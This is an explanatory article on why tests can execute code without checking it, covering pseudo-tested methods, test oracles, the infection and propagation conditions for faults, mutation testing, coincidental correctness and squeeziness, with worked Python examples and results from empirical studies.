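# Pseudo-tested code, weak assertions and the gap between what tests run and what they check

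## How can a test run code without checking it?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging whether it behaves correctly. Developers automate much of this by writing tests, which are small pieces of code that call the program and either pass or fail. A test can run the program without checking much of the result, so a test suite may execute every line of a program and still pass when part of it is wrong or missing.

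In the extreme case, tests run a method (a named block of code that other code can call), but none of them fails if someone deletes everything inside the method. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) introduced the term *pseudo-tested* for such methods in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* and found them in all 14 Java projects they examined.

### The basic terms

A *unit test* exercises a small piece of code, usually one method or one class. A *system test* runs a complete program, or a large part of one, and compares the end result, such as a report or a log file, with the expected one. A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour counts as correct. Automated tests typically implement their oracle in *assertions*, statements that fail the test if a stated condition does not hold (Baral and Offutt, 2019, *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*). A test can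 also have an *implicit oracle*, which judges behaviour without a written check. For example, the test fails if the program crashes.

*Coverage* is the share of a program that a test suite executes, and tools measure it at different levels. Method coverage counts the methods that at least one test enters, and statement coverage counts the individual statements that tests execute. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so for full coverage a suite must make each "if" condition come out both true and false.

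Coverage measures only how much of the code the tests run. To also measure whether the tests check what that code does, researchers put faults in the program on purpose. A *mutant* is a copy of the program with one such change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test suite *kills* the mutant if some test fails on it; otherwise the mutant *survives*. The *mutation score* is the fraction of mutants killed.

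### A test that adds six

Niedermayr and colleagues open their paper with a Java class that keeps a running total. In Python, the class and its only test come to this:

```python
class Calculation:
    def __init__(self):
        self._total = 0

    def add(self, x):
        self._total += x

    def is_even(self):
        return self._total % 2 == 0

def test_calculation():
    c = Calculation()
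    c.add(6)
    assert c.is_even()
```

A new object starts with a total of 0. The test adds 6, checks whether the total is even, gets "true" and passes. It has executed every statement in all three methods, and the class has no "if" statements, so coverage is 100% at the method, statement and branch level.

Now suppose the programmer forgot to write the body of `add`. The total stays at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes, and `add` is pseudo-tested.

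The empty body is only one of many wrong versions that pass. A version that adds twice its argument reaches 12, which is even. A version that ignores its argument and always adds 2 also passes. Subtraction passes too, but no test that uses only the class's public methods could detect it. The class exposes only whether its total is even, and adding or subtracting the same number has the same effect on that. Such a change is an *equivalent mutant*, a mutant that behaves exactly like the original, and it lowers the mutation score without indicating any weakness in the tests.

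The test has 100% coverage but kills only two of four non-equivalent mutants, a mutation score of 50%. It kills the mutant that starts the total at 1, which makes the total 7, and the one that reverses the comparison in `is_even`. The empty `add` and the `add` that doubles its argument survive.

The method `is_even` is slightly better tested than `add`. If its body is replaced with a constant "false", the test fails, but with a constant "true" it still passes. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) call a method *required* if the tests execute it and check at least one of its effects. Niedermayr and colleagues had called such methods "tested". Vera-Pérez and colleagues dropped that word because a required method can still have behaviour that no test checks, as `is_even` does.

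A coverage tool records which code runs when a program is given some inputs. A test's verdict also depends on the oracle, so a developer can weaken the oracle without changing the coverage figure. If you delete the word `assert` in the test above but keep the call to `is_even`, coverage is still 100%, but the test now passes for any version of the class that does not crash. The exception is code that only an assertion calls, which drops out of the coverage count when the assertion is deleted. Deleting the whole last line, for example, lowers coverage to two methods out of three, because nothing else calls `is_even`.

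Fowler (2004), in *Assertion Free Testing*, recounts a second-hand story about a contractor that proudly showed its client tests for every public method, written in JUnit, the standard Java testing tool. All the tests passed, but none contained an assertion.

### What does the judging

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on oracles, which determine a test's verdict, and sorted them into four groups. The largest group, with 317 publications, covers *specified* oracles, which check a program against a formal statement of what it should do. Barr and colleagues include assertions in this group, treating them as fragments of a specification inside the code.

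Another 245 publications concern *derived* oracles, which testers build from something they already have. In regression testing, the previous version of the program serves as the oracle for the next one, so any fault in the old version counts as correct behaviour. A second program that another team wrote independently can also serve as the oracle. Or the tester may know a relation that must hold between two runs. For a program that computes the exponential function, the results for *a* and −*a* must multiply to 1 (within rounding), so a tester can check the pair without knowing either correct value.

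Implicit oracles account for 76 publications. They detect problems such as crashes, buffer overflows and deadlocks, and they require no knowledge of what the program is for. This makes them easy to apply but very limited. For example, they can't detect an `add` that does nothing, because it doesn't crash. Barr and colleagues point out that even a crash is not always a failure, since what is abnormal for one system may be normal for another. The last 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to check the output.

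Many tests without assertions rest on the implicit oracle, sometimes for a good reason. *Checked coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2013) describes a test from Jaxen, a Java library for XPath, which is a language for addressing parts of XML documents. The test passes a list of path expressions to a parser but doesn't check what the parser returns. It was written to check the syntax of the expressions, since the parser throws an exception when it finds a syntax error. But the test also executes 83% of the parser's statements, and it is the only test in the main suite that runs the parser. The coverage report can therefore make the parser look well tested, even though the suite would still pass if the parser returned nonsense.

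Even a pseudo-tested method has some protection from its tests. Niedermayr and colleagues note that tests can still reveal a fault in such a method if the fault causes an exception.

### Oracles as predicates

In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) revised a mathematical framework for testing that Gourlay published in 1983. Gourlay's framework allowed each testing system only one oracle, which had to accept correct programs but could also accept every incorrect one. Staats and colleagues replaced this oracle with a set of possible oracles. Each is a predicate *o*(*t*, *p*) that is true if program *p* passes test *t*.

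They then added a predicate, corr(*t*, *p*, *s*), which is true if *p* actually meets the specification *s* when it runs *t*. Here *s* stands for the ideal requirements, not for any document, which may contain mistakes. In general nobody can compute this predicate, but we can use it to describe exactly how an oracle can go wrong.

- An oracle is *complete* if corr(*t*, *p*, *s*) ⇒ *o*(*t*, *p*): every correct run passes.
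- An oracle is *sound* if *o*(*t*, *p*) ⇒ corr(*t*, *p*, *s*): every run that passes is correct.

A perfect oracle is both sound and complete. An oracle is incomplete if it expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334 in an application where that precision is fine. One that checks only some of the outputs is unsound. Staats and colleagues observe that people usually design oracles to be complete, and that oracles in practice are rarely sound. If they are right, tests usually err by letting wrong behaviour through.

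From here on, a *false positive* is a wrong program that a test suite accepts. Some research on oracles uses the term in the opposite sense. In *State Field Coverage* (2025), for example, a false positive is a correct execution that the oracle flags as an error.

With the oracle in the notation, the difference between coverage and mutation becomes a difference in what the formulas contain. A coverage criterion is a predicate over a program, a specification and a set of tests. No oracle appears in it. A test set *TS* with oracle *o* satisfies the mutation criterion for a set of mutants *M* if

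for every *m* in *M* there is a *t* in *TS* such that not *o*(*t*, *m*).

A weaker *o* may no longer meet this condition, even though no coverage figure changes. The same notation can define a pseudo-tested method. Let *p′* be the program with one method emptied. The method is pseudo-tested if some test in the suite executes it and *o*(*t*, *p′*) is true for every test *t* in the suite.

Staats and colleagues also prove that adding assertions to an oracle never stops it from catching anything it caught before, whatever tests are run. The proof assumes that the oracle is complete both before and after the addition, so the new assertions must not reject correct behaviour.

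One of their examples, a faulty program only a few lines long, best shows how much depends on the oracle. In each round of a loop, the program outputs the number it stored in the previous round, then stores a new input. It should store the input unchanged, but it stores twice the input. The input can be any of the hundred integers from −49 to 50.

Suppose a tester runs all hundred possible one-round tests. Each executes every statement, including the faulty one. An oracle that checks only the output cannot catch the fault, because the doubled number would not be output until the next round. An oracle that also checks the stored number is certain to catch it. With a single random two-round test, the output-only oracle catches the fault with probability 0.99, missing it only when the first input is 0. The oracle that also checks the stored number catches it with probability 0.9999.

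One two-round test is better than a hundred one-round tests under the first oracle but slightly worse under the second, so which set of tests is better depends on the oracle. Under the output-only oracle, the hundred tests reach full coverage and try every possible input for one round, yet they cannot find the fault.

### Three reasons for a wrong pass

*Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (Hossain and Dwyer, 2022) lists four conditions that a fault must meet before a test reveals it. Coverage guarantees only that the faulty code runs. Once it has run, the program can still pass the test for three reasons. The `Calculation` class with its empty `add` can illustrate all three, with 100% coverage each time.

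The test's inputs may not expose the error. If the test adds 0 instead of 6, the correct total is 0, and the empty method also leaves it at 0, so every value in the program is correct throughout. Catching the error takes a different input, because no extra assertion, however strict, would fail.

An error can also arise and then disappear before the output, as it does in the original test. After adding 6, the total should be 6 but is 0, so the program's internal state is wrong. `is_even` then takes the remainder on division by 2, which is the same for both numbers, so it returns the correct answer, "true", and no stricter check of that answer could detect the error. The tester can choose an input whose error reaches the output (add 5 and assert that the total is odd), or use an oracle that reads the total itself.

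Finally, the output may be wrong and nothing checks it. If the test adds 5 and calls `is_even` without an assertion, the method returns "true" where it should return "false", but the test ignores the result. An oracle that checks only part of the output can also miss errors. *Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2025) gives the example of a method that wraps text in an XML tag. Its test asserts only that the result contains the closing tag, so the method could drop the text entirely or garble the opening tag and the test would still pass. In both examples, the inputs are adequate but an assertion is missing.

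In Staats and colleagues' terms, if the specification covers only outputs, the oracle is unsound only when the output is wrong and nothing checks it. In the other two cases the program is faulty but behaves correctly on that test, so even a perfect oracle would pass it.

The later sections rely on this distinction because the remedies differ. When a test passes wrongly because of its inputs, adding assertions will not help. But whether an error has vanished or reached an unchecked output can depend on how much of the program the test can access. Vera-Pérez and colleagues describe a list class that increases a private version number whenever someone adds an item, while the test asserts only the size of the list. The method that increases the number is pseudo-tested. If the class offered a way to read the version number, it would be an unchecked output, and one more assertion would fix the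 problem. Because the class keeps the number private, a developer would have to change the program before any ordinary test could check it.

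## What must happen before a fault makes a test fail?

A fault makes a test fail only if four steps happen, and in each of the three wrong passes of the `Calculation` class, a different step did not happen. The test has to execute the faulty code. That code then has to put the program into a wrong *state*, meaning that some variable holds a value it would not hold in the correct program. The error has to reach an output, and the test has to check the part of the output that is wrong. Testing researchers call these steps execution (or *reachability*), *infection*, *propagation* and checking (or *revealability*).

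### Twenty inputs and one fault

Suppose a function should compute y = x + 2 and return y divided by 10, rounded down. The programmer has multiplied by 2 instead of adding 2:

```python
def scale(x):
    y = 2 * x      # should be x + 2
    return y // 10
```

Let x be any whole number from 0 to 19. For these inputs the correct function never returns more than 2, so a developer might write a test that asserts only that the result is below 3. This assertion never rejects the correct function. Coverage is 100% whichever input the developer picks, because a single call executes every statement. Whether the test catches the fault depends on the input:

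| Input x | What happens | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No infection: 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 3, 4, 8, 9 | y is wrong, but the result is right | 6 |
| 5 to 7, 10 to 14 | The result is wrong, but still below 3 | 8 |
| 15 to 19 | The result is 3 and the test fails | 5 |

All 20 inputs execute the fault, 19 infect the state, 13 change the output and 5 make the test fail. As a chain of fractions, this is

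20/20 × 19/20 × 13/19 × 5/13 = 1/4.

Each fraction counts only the inputs that got through the previous step, so the product is exact.

As with `Calculation`, the right repair to the test depends on which step in the chain fails. For x = 10, a stricter assertion would catch the fault. For x = 8, the test needs to check y itself or use another input, and for x = 2 it needs another input. A test that compared the result with the exact correct value would fail on 13 of the 20 inputs.

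On inputs such as 2 and 8, the program is *coincidentally correct*, meaning the faulty code runs but the output is still right. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) found that such runs far outnumber failing tests in a collection of real Java faults.

### Where the conditions come from

Larry Morell described infection and propagation under slightly different names in a 1984 technical report. Voas (1990) summarises his two conditions in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*. The *creation condition* is true in states where replacing a piece of code with an alternative changes the computation. The *propagation condition* is true when two different states lead to different outputs. In the example above, the creation condition for replacing x + 2 with 2x is x ≠ 2.

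Morell (1990), in *A theory of fault-based testing*, assumes that a program can be wrong only in limited ways, each corresponding to an alternative for some expression in it. The aim of testing is then to show that particular faults are absent. Morell holds that every correct run proves the program does not contain certain faults, so a test that finds no error is still useful. For example, if `scale` returns the correct value 1 for x = 10, the programmer cannot have written 2x, which would have given 2. The same result for x = 8 does not rule out 2x.

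In *Testing based on the RELAY model of error detection*, Richardson and Thompson (1987) refined Morell's ideas by following an error through each operation. In their model, an error *originates* in the smallest part of an expression that contains the fault. It must then *transfer* through the rest of the statement, and through later statements that use the wrong value, until it reaches the output. They compare this to runners passing a baton in a relay race.

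Richardson and Thompson's example is the statement X := U * V, which should read X := B * V. An error originates exactly when U and B have different values, and it then transfers to X unless V is zero. A later statement multiplies X by B, and the error disappears there if B is zero. If no input can make the output wrong, the program is equivalent to a correct one, and they do not count the difference as a fault.

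RELAY also distinguishes a standard oracle, which checks only the output, from a *context oracle*, which includes the correct values of variables at intermediate points. The oracle that also checked the stored number in Staats and colleagues' loop example is like a context oracle.

In 1991, DeMillo and Offutt published a method that generates test data from constraints. According to Voas and Miller's *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, the method considers execution and infection but not propagation. In the `scale` example, x = 3 meets only those two conditions, because it makes y 6 instead of 5 but still gives the right result.

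Ammann and Offutt's later RIP model has three conditions: reachability, infection and propagation. The last is met when some output is wrong. Li and Offutt extended the model to RIPR by adding revealability. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) explains that they did so because, in automated testing, the oracle must also reveal the failure.

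### How PIE estimates each probability

Voas wanted to find the places in a program where tests could easily miss a fault. His 1990 dissertation gives an example for each of the first three steps. Tests can miss a fault in code that rarely runs. If a statement computes the remainder of x divided by 10,000,000, and x is almost always between 0 and 100, tests can miss a wrong constant because many other constants give the same remainder. And if a program outputs x times y, and y is almost always zero, a wrong x seldom affects the output.

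*PIE* (Voas, 1992), short for propagation, infection and execution, presented a technique for estimating how likely each step is. Voas and Miller describe how it works for a single *location*, such as an assignment or the condition of an "if" statement. The tester first chooses a distribution from which to draw random inputs.

- **Execution.** The tool adds a print command at the location, runs the program and counts the share of inputs that trigger the command.
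- **Infection.** The tool changes the code at the location and compares the state just after it with the state that the original code produces. In Voas and Miller's example, ten runs execute the location 1,000 times and the states differ 345 times, so the estimate is 0.345. The tool repeats this with many different changes.
- **Propagation.** Here the tool changes data instead of code. It stops the program just after the location, puts a random value into one variable and lets the program continue. If the output changes in 3 of 10 trials, the estimate is 0.3. The tool then does the same for other variables.

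PIE needs no oracle, because it only compares the program with altered versions of itself and never judges whether the original is right.

To combine the estimates, Voas starts from the case of one particular fault, which must be the only fault in the program. Its failure rate is

P(execution) × P(infection, given execution) × P(propagation, given infection).

This is exact, like the chain of fractions above. For `scale` it gives 1 × 19/20 × 13/19 = 13/20.

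Because the tester does not know the fault in practice, Voas multiplies the lowest infection estimate for any change at the location by the lowest propagation estimate for any variable there. The product, which he calls the *latent failure rate*, estimates the lowest probability that a fault at this location would cause a failure once a run reaches it. He leaves out the execution rate so that a low value does not obscure the other two estimates. The figure for a whole program is the lowest figure for any of its paths.

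This multiplication is no longer exact. The two estimates come from separate experiments, so multiplying them assumes that infection and propagation are independent, meaning that inputs that infect the state are as likely as other inputs to let an error through. Suppose that 50% of inputs infect and 70% propagate. Under independence, 35% do both. But the 30% of inputs that block errors could all be among the 50% that infect, in which case only 20% would do both.

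Voas offers a more cautious formula for this worst case, infection − (1 − propagation), which here gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The result can be negative. With 50% infection and 5% propagation it is −0.45, which cannot be a probability. Voas treats a negative result as a warning that, in the worst case, a fault at that location would never make the output incorrect.

Both formulas also rely on random values behaving like the errors real faults cause. Suppose a tester applies PIE to the correct version of `scale`, with 2x as the only change to the code, and puts random whole numbers from 0 to 39 into y. The infection estimate is 19/20. The propagation estimate is 3/4, because a quarter of the random values give the same result as the correct y. Multiplying them gives about 0.71, and the cautious formula gives 0.70. Yet the real fault changes the output on only 13 of 20 inputs, or 0.65, because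 the errors it causes are more likely than random ones to disappear in the division. Voas's dissertation describes another method that avoids random values by tracking the wrong states that the code changes produce.

Voas and Miller define *testability* as the probability that tests will reveal a fault if the program contains one. This differs from how easily tests can cover the program. A program without branches or loops is trivial to cover, but tests can still miss its faults, as with `scale`.

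A testability estimate affects how much confidence a tester can take from passing tests. If a fault would cause a failure on at least a share θ of random inputs, the probability that *n* independent random tests all pass is at most (1 − θ)ⁿ. For 20 tests, this limit is about 0.3% when θ = 1/4 but 82% when θ = 1/100, so in the second case 20 passes would be weak evidence that the fault is absent. Voas and Miller propose writing programs with high testability so that tests cannot easily miss small faults, but they call the technique experimental and had not yet shown that industrial programs could reach the necessary level.

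PIE also follows a fault only as far as the output, so its figure is accurate only if the tests would notice any wrong output. In the `scale` example, the fault changes the output on 65% of inputs, but the test that asserts only that the output is below 3 fails on 25%.

### Weak and strong mutation

Mutation testing can check more or fewer steps of the same chain. In *weak mutation*, a test kills a mutant if it executes the changed code and the change infects the program's state. *Strong mutation* also requires the error to propagate. Weak mutation takes less computation because a tool can stop the run just after the changed statement and compare the state with that of the original program.

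*Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) works through the conditions for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, A and B. The function first stores A as its answer, then replaces it with B if B is smaller. If a mutant stores B at the start instead, the state is wrong whenever A and B differ, so the inputs A = 5 and B = 3 kill the mutant weakly. But the original function then replaces 5 with 3, and both versions return 3. To kill the mutant strongly, B must be greater than A.

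Researchers differ on whether strong mutation includes the checking step. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* requires only the first three steps, while *Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing with Focal Methods* (2018) requires all four. The choice makes a large difference when assertions are weak. With the faulty `scale` as a mutant of the correct one, 19 of the 20 inputs kill it weakly. Under the three-step definition, 13 kill it strongly by changing the output, but under the four-step definition only 5 do, because only those make the test fail. A mutation score counts test failures, so it depends on all four steps.

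*Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing with Focal Methods* also describes *firm mutation*, which lies between weak and strong mutation. The user decides which part of the program's state must differ for the mutant to count as detected. The paper cites empirical evidence that strong mutation is more powerful than the other two.

### What to repair when a mutant survives

A mutation report lists the surviving mutants but does not show which step failed. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, traced this for ten mutants in a small case study. Their program, part of a chat interface for AI agents, rebuilds the visible conversation from events that may arrive twice, late or in the wrong order.

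The initial suite had eleven checks. It accepted a version believed to be correct and rejected one with many deliberate defects, which is the usual evidence offered for such a suite. Yet it missed a mutant that no longer recognised repeated events by their identifiers. In the tests, a separate guard based on sequence numbers blocked the repeated events first, so removing the identifier check did not change the results.

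Xu and Tao added a twelfth check to catch this mutant and froze the suite. They then got ten new mutants from a reader who knew the system description and the check titles but had not seen the test inputs. The suite killed five of the ten.

To find out why the others survived, Xu and Tao ran each mutant alongside the correct version and compared their internal states and visible outputs after every step. Three of the survivors never infected the state. One ignored case when it compared session identifiers, but no test used two identifiers that differed only in case. No assertion, however strict, could have caught these three on the existing inputs.

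The other two surviving mutants corrupted the internal state, but the error never reached anything the suite checked. One recorded only the most recent event, so it could not recognise an older event that arrived again. Its record was wrong from the second event onward, but no test repeated an event after a different one had arrived. A developer could catch such a mutant by adding a test with that sequence or by letting the checks read the internal record.

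For each of the five surviving mutants, Xu and Tao first wrote down which kind of input was missing, then added one test with that kind of input and reused the existing assertions. Every mutant failed the check they had predicted. This supports their diagnosis, but it doesn't give a new score for the suite, because they designed the tests after studying those same mutants. The original score of five out of ten also doesn't estimate how many natural faults the suite would catch, because the program was synthetic and the mutants came from someone trying to get past the checks.

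In this case study, the tests killed every mutant that changed a visible output, so none went undetected at the checking step. But Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants*, found that developers could catch up to 84% of the surviving mutants in the Java projects they studied by adding assertions to existing tests. By contrast, *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* reports that mutants go undetected mainly because of failed propagation. The two findings may differ partly because the studies draw the line between propagation and checking in different places. Du and colleagues count any wrong value in memory that the test can access as checkable by an assertion, even if the program never outputs it.

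## How often does faulty code run and still give the right output?

*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier estimates ranging from 7.4% to 78%, but reports a rate of zero for real faults in single Java methods. Some researchers count every passing test that ran the faulty code, while others count only tests in which an error arose and then vanished. They also look for the error in different places, such as the end of a method or the final output of a whole program.

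### Weak and strong coincidental correctness

Coincidental correctness is *weak* if the faulty code runs but never puts the program into a wrong state. It is *strong* if the state becomes wrong but the error disappears before the output. Many researchers call the strong form *failed error propagation*, and some call it error masking or fault masking.

Abou Assi and colleagues illustrate the weak form with a function that returns the middle one of three numbers x, y and z. One line stores y where it should store x. A test with the inputs 3, 3 and 5 runs this line, but x and y are equal, so the stored value is still correct and the test passes. With 2, 1 and 3, the function returns 1 instead of 2 and the test fails.

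### Real bugs under the developers' own tests

Defects4J is a collection of real bugs from six open-source Java projects, each with its fix and a set of tests. Abou Assi and colleagues studied all 395 bugs it contained at the time. For each bug, students added two checks to the faulty program by hand, and two of the researchers independently validated each check. The first check prints a message whenever the faulty code runs. The second prints a message if the state just after the faulty code differs from what the fixed code would have produced. In a case-insensitive text search, for example, the second check repeats the search with the fixed code and compares the answers.

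The researchers then ran each project's tests on its faulty versions. They found 930 failures, 35,466 cases of strong coincidental correctness and 56,274 cases of the weak form, or 38 strong and about 60 weak cases for every failure. When a test ran the faulty code, it failed only about 1% of the time.

One project, the Closure Compiler, dominates these totals. It rewrites JavaScript programs to make them smaller, and it had 89 strong and 147 weak cases per failure. Without it, the ratios drop to 7.2 and 8.3, and about 6% of the tests that ran the faulty code failed.

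Abou Assi and colleagues took a passing test to mean that the output was correct, so they counted a test as strongly coincidentally correct even if a wrong value reached the output but no assertion checked it. They acknowledge this and argue that it makes no difference to their aims. The 35,466 strong cases are therefore only an upper limit on how often errors vanished before reaching the output.

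Abou Assi and colleagues also asked whether coincidental correctness is less common in unit tests than in system tests. Defects4J doesn't label its tests by level, so they used the number of methods each test executes to estimate it. The average ranged from 9 methods in Commons Lang, a library of basic utilities, to 734 in the Closure Compiler. Coincidental correctness occurred at every level and became more common as tests executed more methods, although the researchers say the trend across the six projects is not very strong.

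A likely reason is that a large test runs more code between the fault and the output, so the error has more chances to disappear. In the strong cases, the program executed more statements after the fault than it did in failing tests. It also executed more conditions, divisions and, above all, remainder operations, which can turn a right and a wrong value into the same result. The pattern was clear in four of the projects but weak in the Closure Compiler and in Joda-Time, a library for dates and times.

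In a smaller experiment, the researchers examined 464 system tests, run on nine faulty versions of two other Java programs, in which an error had vanished. In every test, the state was still wrong when the faulty method returned, so the error disappeared later. But the state they compared included local variables, which cease to exist when a method returns, so some of the errors may never have been visible outside the method.

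### Following errors to the end of a method or program

Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014) ran 7,140,000 tests on 30 programs for *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation* and found failed error propagation in one test in ten, on average. According to Jahangirova and colleagues, the programs were written in C and the faults were 1,408 mutants.

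Jahangirova and colleagues studied whether real faults behave the same way. They used the Defects4J bugs without the developers' tests or assertions. To generate their own tests, they extended EvoSuite, a Java test generator, and aimed for 1,000 different runs through each fault. They ran the faulty and the fixed method on the same inputs and compared the values of variables at matching points. They counted an error as having propagated if anything visible outside the method differed, even if a developer might not have thought to check it.

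They repeated the experiment with mutants of some of the fixed methods. At the system level, they could use only the Closure Compiler, because the other five projects are libraries with no complete program to run. They gave it JavaScript files from popular projects and compared the output files of the faulty and fixed versions.

| Faults and level | Runs | Effect visible outside | Error vanished |
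|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults, single methods | 258,372 | 139,010 | 0 |
| Mutants, single methods | 889,375 | 449,735 | 33,362 (3.75%) |
| Real faults, whole program | 528 | 424 | 60 (11.4%) |

With real faults in single methods, every error in the state had an effect visible outside the method. This happened in 54% of the runs. In the rest, the state never became wrong, so all the coincidental correctness in this experiment was weak.

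Despite this zero, an error can vanish inside the faulty method. In the whole-program experiment, the researchers found eight runs in which this happened, all involving one real bug. The first experiment didn't include that bug because the generator had produced no tests for it. The tool also didn't compare states inside loops, so it could overlook an error that arose and disappeared within the same loop.

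The 11.4% figure for the whole program is much less certain than you would expect from the number of runs, because another set of bugs could easily give a very different rate. The JavaScript files reached only 22 of the 132 bugs, and all 60 vanished errors came from four of these bugs, with 41 from a single one.

### Why the studies disagree

The study by Androutsopoulos and colleagues differs from the single-method experiment in at least three ways: it used mutants, C programs and the output of a whole program. The other two experiments by Jahangirova and colleagues help to separate the effects of these differences. When they replaced real faults with mutants but still tested single Java methods, the rate rose from 0 to 3.75%. When they kept real faults but looked at the output of a whole program, it rose from 0 to 11.4%. So both the kind of fault and its distance from the output seem to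 matter.

Jahangirova and colleagues read the fixes to find out why the real faults propagated so reliably. In 35% of the methods, the developer had changed a return statement or added an "if" that returns a value or throws an exception, so little or no code runs between the fault and the return to the caller. In another 13% of the bugs, the rest of the method carries any error through to the result. For example, one statistical method multiplied by a weight where it should have divided, then added the product to a running total and returned the total. These two patterns leave many of the bugs unexplained.

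Real faults do not always propagate. The 78% at the top of the range comes from a 1996 study of 12 real faults in a C program of about 1,000 lines. Jahangirova and colleagues suspect that Java helps faults propagate because its style encourages small methods, where little happens between a fault and the return statement.

The results of the two Defects4J studies differ more sharply. On largely the same bugs, one found tens of thousands of strong cases and the other found none in single methods. However, they used different tests and oracles. A developer's test may reach the faulty method through hundreds of other methods, and the result is checked only by the assertions the developer wrote. The generated tests ran the method many times on varied inputs, and the oracle compared everything visible outside it. Both findings can be right if errors usually spread beyond the faulty method but then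 either disappear before the developer's test can check them or are missed by its assertions. Neither study shows how much each contributes.

Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, ran more than 43,000 mutants of ten open-source projects in 1.1 million test runs. They compared the program's state in each run with that of the original program, first when the mutated method returned and again at the end of the test. Of the runs with a wrong state when the method returned, 84.9% to 92.6%, depending on the project, still had a wrong state at the end, so the error vanished in roughly 7% to 15%. That is close to the one in ten that Androutsopoulos and colleagues found, although the two figures are shares of different totals.

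Du and colleagues report a noticeable gap between how often errors lasted to the end of a test and how often the test failed. They estimate that checking states the tests had left unchecked could kill 18.5% to 89.4% of surviving mutants. Their measure somewhat overstates how often errors propagate, because it counts an error that vanished before the method returned as never having infected the state. Still, for Java unit tests, their results and the zero reported by Jahangirova and colleagues both suggest that missing checks deserve attention before vanished errors do.

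### Squeeziness

A wrong program state can lead to the right output only if the rest of the program turns it and the correct state into the same output. Clark and Hierons (2011) call this a *collision* in *Squeeziness*. They propose estimating the risk of collisions from how much information a piece of code destroys, which doesn't require knowing where the faults are.

Their measure uses *entropy*, which expresses in bits how uncertain a value is. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

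H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

For *n* equally likely values, this is simply log₂ *n*. The *squeeziness* of a function with input I and output O is the entropy that it loses:

Sq = H(I) − H(O).

If y is a whole number from 0 to 19, with all 20 values equally likely, its entropy is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Dividing y by 10 and rounding down leaves two equally likely results, 0 and 1, with an entropy of 1 bit. The squeeziness, which is the entropy lost, is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Adding 1 to y instead gives 20 different results, so the squeeziness is zero and no error in y can disappear at that step.

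Two different values of y picked at random collide (give the same rounded result) with probability 9/19, or about 47%. After adding 1, the probability is zero. With rounding, the wrong values from a particular fault can collide with the right ones more or less than 47% of the time, because they are not random.

Voas and Miller had earlier used a simpler measure, the number of possible inputs divided by the number of possible outputs. This ratio ignores how the inputs are distributed among the outputs. Clark and Hierons compare two functions that each map six inputs to two outputs, so both have a ratio of 3. One sends five inputs to the same output and loses 1.93 bits of information. The other splits them three and three and loses 1.58 bits. Two different inputs chosen at random give the same output with probability 2/3 in the first function and 2/5 in the second, a difference that is reflected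 in squeeziness but not in the ratio.

Clark and Hierons tested both measures on randomly generated ways of grouping inputs. The correlation with the probability of a collision was above 0.96 for Squeeziness and 0.58 to 0.89 for the ratio. Real programs are not random functions, so these correlations may not hold for them.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested this idea on programs. They defined five entropy measures for the code after a fault, and two of them had a rank correlation of close to 0.95 with failed error propagation, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Their experiments used complete information about the program's states, which developers rarely have. Clark and Hierons also say that squeeziness is intractable to compute directly.

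Patel, Hierons and Clark (2022), in *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability*, therefore reduced the work by measuring the loss once for the whole program instead of after every possible fault location. To compare programs with different inputs, they divided the loss by the entropy of the input. For example, a function that multiplies two dice rolls has an input entropy of 5.17 bits and an output entropy of 4.04, so it loses 1.13 bits, or about 22%.

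On 18 C programs, this single figure had a rank correlation of just over 0.77 with the rate at which errors failed to reach the output. A version that measures the loss from every point in the program and weights the results needs much more computation, but reached only 0.78. The estimates changed little across the 30 test suites Patel and colleagues used, so a sample of inputs might be enough for a developer.

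A tester could use such a measure to choose between inputs that reach the same statement by different paths. A coverage tool treats these inputs alike, but an error is more likely to survive on the path that destroys less information. It is unclear how well this would work for real faults. Both studies used mutants, and Jahangirova and colleagues found that mutants and real faults can behave differently.

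### Misleading evidence about where the fault is

Coincidental correctness also makes a fault harder to find after a test has failed. *Fault localization* tools rank the lines of a program as more suspicious if failing tests execute them and passing tests don't. A passing run therefore counts as evidence that the code it executed is sound, which is misleading when the run passed by luck.

One common formula, Tarantula, computes

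suspiciousness = F / (F + P),

where F is the share of failing tests that execute the line and P is the share of passing tests that do. Abou Assi and colleagues apply it to their function for the middle number, with one failing and five passing tests. The failing test executes the faulty line, so F = 1. The lucky test with inputs 3, 3 and 5 executes it too, so P = 1/5 and the score is 0.83. Without the lucky test it would be 1.

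The faulty line still ranks first in that example, but a sound line can outrank it in other cases. *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness* (Feyzi and Parsa, 2018) describes a function that computes the sum, quotient and maximum of two numbers and returns whichever one the caller requests. A fault makes the maximum wrong whenever the first number is larger. In three of the six passing tests, the faulty line runs but the function returns the sum or the quotient, so the wrong maximum never reaches the output. The faulty line scores 0.67, while the sound line that computes the quotient scores 0.75. Removing those three tests raises the faulty line's score to 1 and leaves the sound line's at 0.75.

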